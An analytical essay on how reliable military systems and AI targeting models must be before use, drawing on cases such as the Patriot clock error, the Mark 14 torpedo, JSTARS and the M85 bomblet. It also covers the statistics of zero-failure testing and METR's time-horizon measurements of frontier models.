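Extra minutes are of little use to an operator who has no independent information. Petrov could wait for the ground radars, but a reviewer with only the outdated record of the school in Minab would have had no reason to stop the strike. The independent source also has to work, and the operator has to know when it isn't working. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that theirs wasn't.

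Training can help if it includes the machine's mistakes. Since 2003 the Army has trained Patriot crews on incidents like the two shootdowns and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Crews also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Both problems are reasons to doubt that a short course will make up for an unreliable recogniser.

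False alarms must be few enough for the reviewer to check each one properly. Soldiers who receive mostly false reports may switch the program off, as Maven's first users in Somalia did. But if alarms are very rare, the reviewer's attention lapses. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's research, described the Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

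Testers can measure how well a particular crew judges a particular machine's recommendations. They could hide known errors among the recommendations, have ordinary operators work through them at the pace of a real operation, and count the errors the operators miss. They should also count the correct recommendations that operators reject, since those rejections do harm too. The Army did not run such a test for Patriot's misclassifications before 2003. A developer who would supply an unreliable model only if a person approves each attack needs the count of missed errors as much as the model's error rate.

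## Whether early fielding repairs a system faster than testing does

Supporters of faster fielding argue that troops will find a system's faults by using it, and that developers can then correct them. Hegseth's January memo relies on such feedback from operators. A test range never fully reproduces a real enemy, and engineers can misjudge which faults will matter to operators. A half-finished system in the field might therefore become dependable sooner than one that spends the same year in tests.

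### A radar aircraft six years ahead of schedule

JSTARS is a US radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground behind enemy lines and sends the picture to commanders. General Schwarzkopf, the US commander in the Gulf, asked for it in 1990 but cancelled the request because the system was still in testing, according to the U.S. Army's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm*. He reconsidered that December, after it did well in an exercise in Europe. The Air Force had only two prototypes and did not expect JSTARS to be ready for service until 1997.

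The JSTARS prototypes flew 54 missions, with one in the air every night of the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (1991). During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, crews reported that no Iraqi reinforcements were coming, and allied commanders counterattacked at once. Army officials called JSTARS the most valuable intelligence and targeting system of the war, according to GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1993).

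Combat also revealed faults. The aircraft ran short of radio capacity because nobody had tried the system with so many operators doing different things at once. Operators wanted different labels and colours on their screens. They also found it useful for mapping things that don't move, which the designers had thought less important. By watching convoys repeatedly cross the same stretch of desert, they found roads missing from their maps.

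JSTARS is good evidence that an unfinished system can help troops, but weaker evidence that using a system repairs it. Four of the 18 people on each flight worked for the maker, Grumman, and kept the equipment running. The programme's managers did not expect the war to shorten development. Aviation Week's *Less Disruptive* reports that Air Force General Fogleman later called it "very disruptive" to testing and development. While both prototypes were in Saudi Arabia, the engineers at home had none to test.

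In early 1996 JSTARS went to Bosnia, which displaced part of its planned operational test, so testers evaluated it on the mission instead. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1997) reports that the Pentagon test office considered only 18 of 71 criteria clearly met, with another 27 undecided, and judged the system unsuitable as tested. Crews lost control of communications on 69 percent of flights and had to reset a central processor on half of them. The contractor had to help with 69 software problems in 41 missions. The Department of Defense replied that crews had resolved most software faults in flight in less than ten minutes. It approved full production five days after the test office reported.

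Combat exposed a radio shortage in 1991, and crews still could not rely on their communications in 1996, although the shortage and the later failures may have had different causes.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine get far more use than two prototypes could. One company, Fire Point, makes the drones that carry out most of Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, according to *Ukraine's top strike-drone maker moves into ballistic missile defense* (Livingstone, 2026). Russian forces keep changing their jamming and camouflage, so test-range results may be out of date by the time a drone reaches the front. The front may be the only place a maker can find out how its drone copes with the latest jamming.

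The war in Ukraine is good evidence that combat prompts makers to redesign their systems, as Anduril did with its Ghost drone, but the public record doesn't show how much each redesign raises the success rate. Anduril gave a rough hit rate for drones early in the war but no later one, and Ukraine's armed forces keep such results secret. Even if a later published rate were higher, the redesign might not be the cause, because crews might have chosen easier targets or the Russians might have moved their jammers.

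### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. Its designers wanted it to pass beneath an enemy ship, where a magnetic exploder would sense the steel hull and set off the charge under the unarmoured bottom. The Navy tried the exploder on a real vessel in 1926 and ran no more destructive tests of it before the war. The chapter *Torpedoes* in the Navy's official ordnance history describes one shot in 1926, which sank an old submarine. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) counts two, one of which failed. The Navy kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not know it existed until 1941.

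The first fault to emerge in the Mark 14 torpedo was that it ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it. Engineers had put the depth control where it misread the water pressure. The instrument that recorded depth during tests was also badly placed and made the same error, so their readings matched. In exercises, crews aimed beneath the target to avoid damaging it or the torpedo, and nobody checked how far below the target the torpedoes passed.

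Submarine captains soon complained that well-aimed torpedoes were not sinking ships. In January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the torpedo, sent experts to Pearl Harbor, and they blamed the crews. That June Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired at fishing nets off Australia and found that the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep on average. By then crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau dismissed Lockwood's result, then accepted it on 1 August after its own investigation.

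Correcting the depth exposed a second fault. Torpedoes now came close enough to ships for the magnetic exploder to respond, and some blew up too early. Through a periscope, an early explosion can look like a hit. Submariners thought about 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated at most 2 percent.

On 24 July 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered submarines and destroyers in his fleet to switch off the magnetic device, which exposed a third fault. The torpedo now had to strike the ship, and it often did so without exploding. The best shots, which hit squarely, were the most likely to fail, because the firing pin slid at right angles to the torpedo's path and a hard, square impact could jam it. A glancing blow let the pin move freely.

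On the same day, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then kept firing torpedoes into it as it lay still. The crew claimed 12 hits with 15 torpedoes, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. The captain took the last torpedo back for inspection. The Navy then reproduced the fault by firing torpedoes at an underwater cliff and dropping warheads onto steel plates. A lighter pin and a stronger spring fixed it. According to Matthews, the whole repair was completed 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

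The delay occurred despite heavy use. According to Defense Media Network, submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records later showed only 109. From the submarine, a failed shot looked much the same whether the captain had aimed badly, the torpedo had run too deep or the pin had jammed. In mid-1943, a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes. Figures like that made it easier for the Bureau to disbelieve the captains.

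The Navy learned in combat that something was wrong with its torpedoes, but it needed controlled tests to find out what. The tests required nets, a cliff and some steel plates, all of which the Navy had in peacetime. Admiral Blandy, who ran the Bureau of Ordnance, wrote during the war that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago".

Germany had a similar experience. Its navy's magnetic exploders did poorly in tests, but it issued them once engineers believed they had fixed the problems. U-boat commanders reported failures as soon as war began in 1939. According to the Naval Submarine League, neither navy had tested its exploder where the earth's magnetic field differed greatly from the field at home.

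### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot crews in the Gulf War got a correction for a fault in how the computer kept time. It came much faster than the submariners' correction did, but still too late to save 28 soldiers.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the missile appears there, the computer keeps tracking it. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in that time shifts the gate away from the missile.

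The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals (0.333...). The computer had room for only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. That lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths, so the clock was wrong by 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. A Scud covers roughly 2,000 metres in a second, so the gate was nearly 700 metres out of place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the error at several points:

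| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After Patriot had been running for about 20 hours, the missile was outside the gate and the system could not track it. The designers had not expected anyone to run it that long, because they had built it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place to guard bases and cities. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The radar searched the wrong place, the battery did not fire, and the missile hit a barracks.

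The Army already knew about the error. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots and found that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Army received this finding on 11 February, and engineers released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had to arrange wartime transport by air and road.

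Crews could have protected themselves in the meantime by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. On 21 February the Patriot office warned them that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long. In the Israeli data, the gate shifted by 20 percent in eight hours. At that rate it would shift by 50 percent in 20 hours, the point at which Patriot loses its target. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long.

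Engineers took only five days to correct a Patriot fault found in use, which supports the case for early fielding. In *Machine Failing*, Ding blames the deaths on the distance between Patriot's users and its software contractors, and argues that developers who take in users' feedback throughout produce safer systems. Ding cites the software that Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, supplied for the 2021 airlift from Kabul as a good example. But the Patriot feedback came from an ally, because American commanders had left their own recorders unused. A test before the war could also have found the fault by leaving one battery switched on for a day, and the Army did run an endurance test after the attack.

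### Interceptors that are almost never used

In 2004 the United States began installing interceptors in underground silos to defend against a small attack by long-range missiles. Each interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" that has to collide with the warhead in space. In 2002 the defence secretary had let the Missile Defense Agency depart from the usual purchasing stages so that it could deploy new equipment as soon as the technology allowed, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

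The tests behind that decision were limited. In the first successful interception, in 1999, test-range data guided the interceptor close to its target before the kill vehicle took over, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Later results were mixed. A test in January 2010 failed, as did a repeat that December, Malenic reported. An interceptor first hit a target representing an intercontinental missile in 2017, 13 years after the first installation, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Two years later the agency fired two interceptors at one such target and succeeded again.

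The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* reports that 20 of the 44 interceptors then deployed carried an older kill vehicle, which had succeeded in two of its four interception tests. Four tests reveal little about its reliability. An interceptor that hits 20 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of at least two hits in four tests, and one that hits 80 percent of the time has the same chance of at most two.

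No country has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the interceptors have produced no combat results to learn from in more than 20 years in their silos. Early fielding may have deterred an attack or offered some protection against one. The test office considers the system, with all its supporting sensors, capable of stopping a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But everything engineers know about how well the interceptors hit their targets comes from tests, as it would have if the interceptors had never been fielded. Their successor was still awaiting a design review in August 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

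Shorter-range defences have had plenty of use. THAAD, a mobile system that stops missiles near the end of their flight, helped to defend Israel in 2025, and the Missile Defense Agency has changed THAAD's hardware and software in response to real attacks. The agency also analysed how its systems performed in these attacks, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, calls this analysis "highly valuable" for improving software and deciding what to test next. But DOT&E also wants the agency to test the THAAD updates properly. And DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot, one of the most heavily used defences in the world, has performed in Ukraine, so it has learned less from Patriot's use than it could have.

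### When use repairs a system

Fielding a system early helps repair it only if failures are frequent enough to reveal a pattern and somebody recognises them as failures of the system. Users have to report them honestly to people who will believe them, and engineers have to find the cause and get a correction to the troops quickly. Until then, the failures must do little harm to troops and bystanders.

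These conditions allow a rough estimate of how many failures a fault causes before it is corrected. Suppose a fault causes *f* failures a day, users recognise and report a share *q* of them, and a correction reaches the troops *d* days after the first report. On average, 1/*q* failures happen up to and including the first one reported, and another *f* × *d* happen before the correction arrives. The figures below are invented.

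| | Drone seeker | Model that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day (*f*) | 10 | 10 |
| Share recognised and reported (*q*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |
| Days from report to correction (*d*) | 7 | 30 |
| Failures before the correction | 72 | 350 |
| Cost of each failure | A drone | Possibly an attack on the wrong people |

These totals are optimistic, because engineers may not believe the first report or be able to find the cause from it. The Bureau of Ordnance, for example, looked for the cause in the wrong place even though it had hundreds of failures to study.

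A drone seeker is the camera and software that keep a drone pointed at its target during the last part of the flight. It is well suited to being improved while in use. A unit may fly dozens of drones a day, and the pilot can often see on the video that the seeker has lost a tank or turned toward a bush. A lost drone costs little compared with a tank. Engineers can study the saved video, and they can load new software before the next flight.

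Some of the seeker's errors are harder to see. If it locks onto a decoy, or onto a civilian van that looks like an army truck, the video may appear to show a perfect hit. If jamming cuts the picture, nobody knows what the seeker did next. Pilots will report misses much more reliably than attacks on the wrong object, and developers who learn only from those reports may produce a seeker that hits both right and wrong targets more often. A developer could reasonably field an imperfect seeker early if a pilot chooses each target and a second drone films the result. Before letting the seeker choose its own targets, the developer would need tests that include vans and decoys.

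A frontier model in a targeting chain meets few of the conditions. The model may read reports, combine them with other data and recommend a building to attack. A wrong recommendation can look just like a correct one. The strike leaves the building in ruins, so the attackers may never learn who was inside. The force that made the mistake also usually decides whether to look for it. When the US military did investigate a civilian's death in Iraq, it could not establish whether AI had contributed to the strike.

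Language models are also difficult to correct. Engineers could trace Patriot's misplaced range gate to an exact calculation, but they can seldom trace a language model's bad recommendation to one faulty step. Retraining the model to avoid one error may change its answers elsewhere. If the armed forces also replace their models every few months, as Hegseth's 30-day target for new releases encourages, a model involved in a mistaken strike may be out of use before investigators finish studying the strike.

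A force can still learn from real operations before it relies on such a model. It could run the model on live intelligence while analysts choose targets without seeing its output, then compare the two sets of targets and investigate every disagreement. This would test the model against a real enemy, with the usual gaps in the data and at the usual pace of work, but its mistakes would not kill anyone. Investigators would also have to check a sample of the cases where the model and the analysts agreed, since both may have relied on the same outdated record.

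## How many trials it takes to show reliability

An armed force that tests a model by comparing its choice of targets with its analysts' has to decide how many cases to compare before relying on the model. A short statistical formula gives the number, but it holds only under conditions that are hard to arrange for a weapon.

### A test with no failures

A recogniser that is right 90 percent of the time will get ten pictures in a row right about one time in three, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. It will get 29 in a row right less than one time in 20. A tester who sees 29 straight successes can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the recogniser is right at least 90 percent of the time.

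The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If a system's success rate is *R* and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. The tester wants that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence required. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, use this formula to find the smallest test that could be enough. If the system fails once, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure, *n*(1 − *R*)*R*ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and keep *n* large enough for the total to stay within 1 − *C*. At 95 percent confidence, the two calculations give these numbers:

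| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If no trial fails, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. Each extra nine in the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore makes the test about ten times as long.

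A confidence level of 95 percent means that a system at or below the required rate would pass by luck no more than one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is good enough. If 20 companies each submit a recogniser that falls just short of 99 percent, about one of them will pass the 299-trial test.

The tester also has to fix the size of the test beforehand. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials but, if one fails, extends the test to 473 and passes the system if no other trial fails. A system with a success rate of exactly 99 percent would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

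A short test can also reject a good system. A system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has only a tenth of the failure rate that the requirement allows, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the tester plans 473 trials from the start and allows one failure, the same system passes 92 percent of the time, so a supplier that is sure of its product should prefer the longer test.

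### When real targets are rare

A system with a 99.9 percent success rate can still produce mostly false alarms. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to stop. A system that classified 99.9 percent of those flights correctly would have mistaken 41 of them for missiles. Even if it had recognised all nine real missiles, only nine of its 50 warnings would have been right.

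The example is illustrative, because no battery saw every flight. But there were about 60 batteries, and several could watch the same aircraft. The board thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error in 1,000, a million observations would have produced 1,000 false alarms. Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft, so either the computers made such errors far less often or most errors did not lead to a shot.

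Limiting false alarms to one in 41,000 flights would require a success rate of about 99.998 percent. A tester would need about 123,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

The share of warnings that are real also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. The Army had sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had still raised 41 false alarms, 96 percent of its warnings would have been real. A test can easily hide this problem, because testers who stage 300 missile attacks and 300 friendly flights will probably see no false alarms from a system that is 99.9 percent accurate.

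### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeating a trial doesn't add an independent one. A recogniser might handle 95 percent of vehicle types perfectly and always fail on the other 5 percent. If a tester picks ten types at random and films each of them 30 times, there is a 60 percent chance that the ten include none of the bad types. The tester would then record 300 straight successes and credit the recogniser with 99 percent reliability. Filming 300 types once each would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

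The trials also have to match the way people will use the system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no method for converting one user's failure rate into another's.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. A recogniser might mistake a tank for a truck only when the tank is parked beside a shipping container. That may happen once in 10,000 random trials, and the testers may never see it. Once the enemy finds out, it will park every tank beside a container, and the failure rate will approach 100 percent with no change in the software.

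When the software changes, the old trials no longer describe the system in use. Programmers usually update a program to remove a fault, and most statistical models of the process assume they succeed. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad correction can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only direct way to gain confidence in the new version is to run it for a long time without a failure.

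Hegseth wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release. To show a success rate of 99.9 percent, a tester who had the whole month would need about 3,000 flawless trials, or 100 a day. A program that labels pictures can get through that many in minutes, provided someone has collected and labelled suitable pictures. A drone that has to fly to its target cannot be tested that often.

### Failures too rare to test for

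Some military systems have to fail far less often than once in 1,000 decisions. A missile-warning computer that makes one judgement a second makes more than 31 million a year. To show that it raises no more than one false alarm a year on average, a tester would have to watch it for about three years without seeing any, which is slow but possible. Showing that it raises no more than one a century would take 300 years.

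Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of reliability testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

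Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each fault as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate is falling and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell below 0.1 percent after programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after they removed 23. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because each remaining fault appears more rarely than the one before.

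Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

They also calculated the chance that a system will keep running without failure when all we know is that it has already done so for *t*₀ hours. Its chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. Testing can justify confidence only for about as long as the test itself lasted.

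The test mileage self-driving cars need depends on which failure is being measured. American drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If some deaths occurred, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

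*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from RAND and two companies for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for the estimate of 8.8 billion miles but not for the estimate of 275 million, because the zero-failure formula behind it doesn't use a bell curve.

It is still possible to show reliability before a system is used. Littlewood and Strigini accept that statistical testing works for modest goals. A few hundred well-chosen trials can show that a recogniser is right 99 percent of the time. The limits of testing apply when a system makes millions of decisions, or when a single failure would be catastrophic.

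### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulated trials, which the Defense Science Board recommended for autonomous systems, cost little. But they are evidence of reliability only to the extent that the simulator matches reality, and checking that requires live trials. If a simulator correctly predicts the results of 59 live trials chosen at random, the zero-failure formula shows only that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. A system that succeeds in 99.9 percent of a million simulated cases might still fail in 5 percent of real ones. Simulation is better for finding the conditions in which a system fails than for showing that it rarely fails.

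Testers can also use earlier evidence. In Bayesian statistics, they start from a stated belief about the system and adjust it as results come in. If an earlier version of a recogniser passed 200 trials without a failure, a tester might count each as half a trial of the new version. The new version would then start with credit for 100 trials and need about 199 more, instead of 299, to show 99 percent reliability.

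The weak point is choosing the credit. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so a supplier could argue for full credit and a sceptic for none. A good record with other products doesn't help much either. If a company has succeeded in all five of its previous projects and nothing else is known, their formula gives a 6 in 7 chance that the sixth will succeed. For very rare failures, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting belief. A tester with only 1,000 hours of results can conclude that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed it already.

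An armed force might instead require two separately built recognisers to agree before an attack, but it could not assume that their errors are independent. If they were, and each wrongly reported a target once in 100 cases, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000, and testers would need just 299 flawless trials of each. Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut, as did Littlewood and Strigini. In experiments, using two separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than this calculation suggests, because some inputs are difficult for everybody and the programs tended to fail on the same ones. Two recognisers that learned from similar pictures of tanks would probably make many of the same mistakes too.

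The surest way to need fewer trials is to restrict what the system is used for. If an army allows a recogniser to be used only on one kind of vehicle, by day and in open desert, it needs to test it only on that vehicle in those conditions. The board recommended designing autonomous systems so that people can tell whether a system is still within its "envelope of competence".

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army restricted Patriot in a similar way. Brookings reports that by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but still allowed automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This rule alone would not have saved the British Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. A restriction is much safer if it depends on something other than the system's classification of the target, such as the place, the time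 of day or a person with a clear view.

### How reliable frontier models are

It is hard to restrict a frontier model to one job, and its success rate varies widely between jobs. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the performance of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside the company. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An average of the two results would not show how reliable the agents were at either job.

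Repeated runs of the same task can also give different results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer cannot tell from one successful demonstration whether the model always succeeds at a task or only sometimes.

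METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed a given share of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but 25 minutes at 80 percent. If METR's curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 99 percent would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

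Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, was doubling every 131 days. By May its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Horizons look shorter in real work. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Figures in an essay by the commentator Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, imply that the agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. So in late 2026 the tasks that agents completed four times in five were still far shorter than those they completed about half the time. Some of the failures may have occurred because the tasks were vague or impossible.

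These horizons are rough measurements. When METR changed its tasks and test equipment, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the speed of improvement hardly changed.

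*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its horizon a long way within that range. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent success falls inside it, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

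Success is also easier to measure in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The research group Epoch AI used its own everyday work to test six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

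Choosing a target is closer to these tasks than to a mathematical proof, because no program can immediately confirm that the people in a building are soldiers. Somebody has to find out who is in the building before testers can count a recommendation as a success or a failure. For 299 recommendations, that might take a team of analysts months.

A less reliable model could still be useful if it passed the cases it was likely to get wrong to a person. That works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Air Force's experimental missile recogniser was not well calibrated. Calibration needs its own trials, and the formula applies to them too. If an army plans to act without review on every answer that a model gives with 99 percent confidence, the testers need at least 299 such answers, all correct, from the conditions in which the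 army will use the model.

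## How a developer could set a threshold for declining

The zero-failure formula gives the number of trials needed to show a success rate, but someone has to choose the rate first. Governments have chosen such figures for mines and cluster munitions, which can kill people long after the soldiers who used them have left. Most of those limits proved hard to verify or keep.

### Earlier limits and what became of them

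*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an international agreement on mines, limits failures in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days.

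If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail one time in 100 and the mines will still meet the stricter limit. Testers could then check each mechanism separately, using a total of 328 mines with no failures, instead of watching 2,995 mines for four months. A battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the rest of the mine is broken. But the agreement doesn't specify a test or a number of trials, so each government judges its own mines.

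Governments could delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had. In the meantime they could use those mines but not transfer them, so the agreement held suppliers to a stricter standard than users. In 1997 many governments signed a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines whatever their failure rate.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Those that fail to explode can kill whoever later picks them up. In June 2008 the Pentagon ruled that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers. It reversed the rule in November 2017, about a year before the limit would have taken effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that the Pentagon blamed too little spending on replacements, and that officials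 also cited a possible war with North Korea.

The 2017 policy let commanders use less reliable munitions in extreme situations and set no deadline for replacing them. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent limit or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. The policy therefore kept a weaker form of the limit for weapons that manufacturers still hoped to sell, but did not take away weapons that troops already had. This is a reason for a developer to set its threshold before the first delivery.

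### The M85 bomblet

The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, shows that a failure rate measured in tests can be far below the rate in combat. Its maker claimed that fewer than 1 percent became duds, according to Ynetnews, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 percent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares the bomblet's failures in Norwegian tests with those in Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. In the tests, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11 percent. At three sites in Lebanon, the rates were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent.

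The Lebanese figures may be too high for the M85 as a whole, because clearance teams reported only sites where they had found duds. But the researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the dud rate they calculated. One researcher worked for a group campaigning against cluster munitions, and another was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. Their evidence against a 1 percent dud rate is strong. At a fourth site, about 20 duds lay within a square 50 metres across. At a 1 percent rate, some 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot, and the ground showed no sign of that.

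The tests had several weaknesses. Norway fired the bomblets onto hard gravel, where the main fuse nearly always worked, so the self-destruct device was needed only 35 times, and it failed in nine of them. The failure rate was 0.92 percent with the weaker propellant charge and 1.47 percent with the stronger one, so whether the M85 met a 1 percent limit depended on which charge the testers used. Even the better result did not show a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because bomblets that failed exactly 1 percent of the time would do at least as well in about three out of ten such tests.

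A low failure rate can also permit a great deal of harm. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, and Norwegian People's Aid points out in *Notice of Re-release* that a 1 percent failure rate would still have left about 40,000 duds. The 2008 convention that banned most cluster munitions bases its exemptions on design features, such as the ability to detect and attack a single target, and sets no permitted failure rate.

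The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also uses a matrix rather than a single rate. Engineers place each hazard in the matrix by the severity and likelihood of the harm. The greater the combined risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. The matrix distinguishes a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance, but it doesn't determine whether anyone should accept a given risk.

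### Three bases for a threshold

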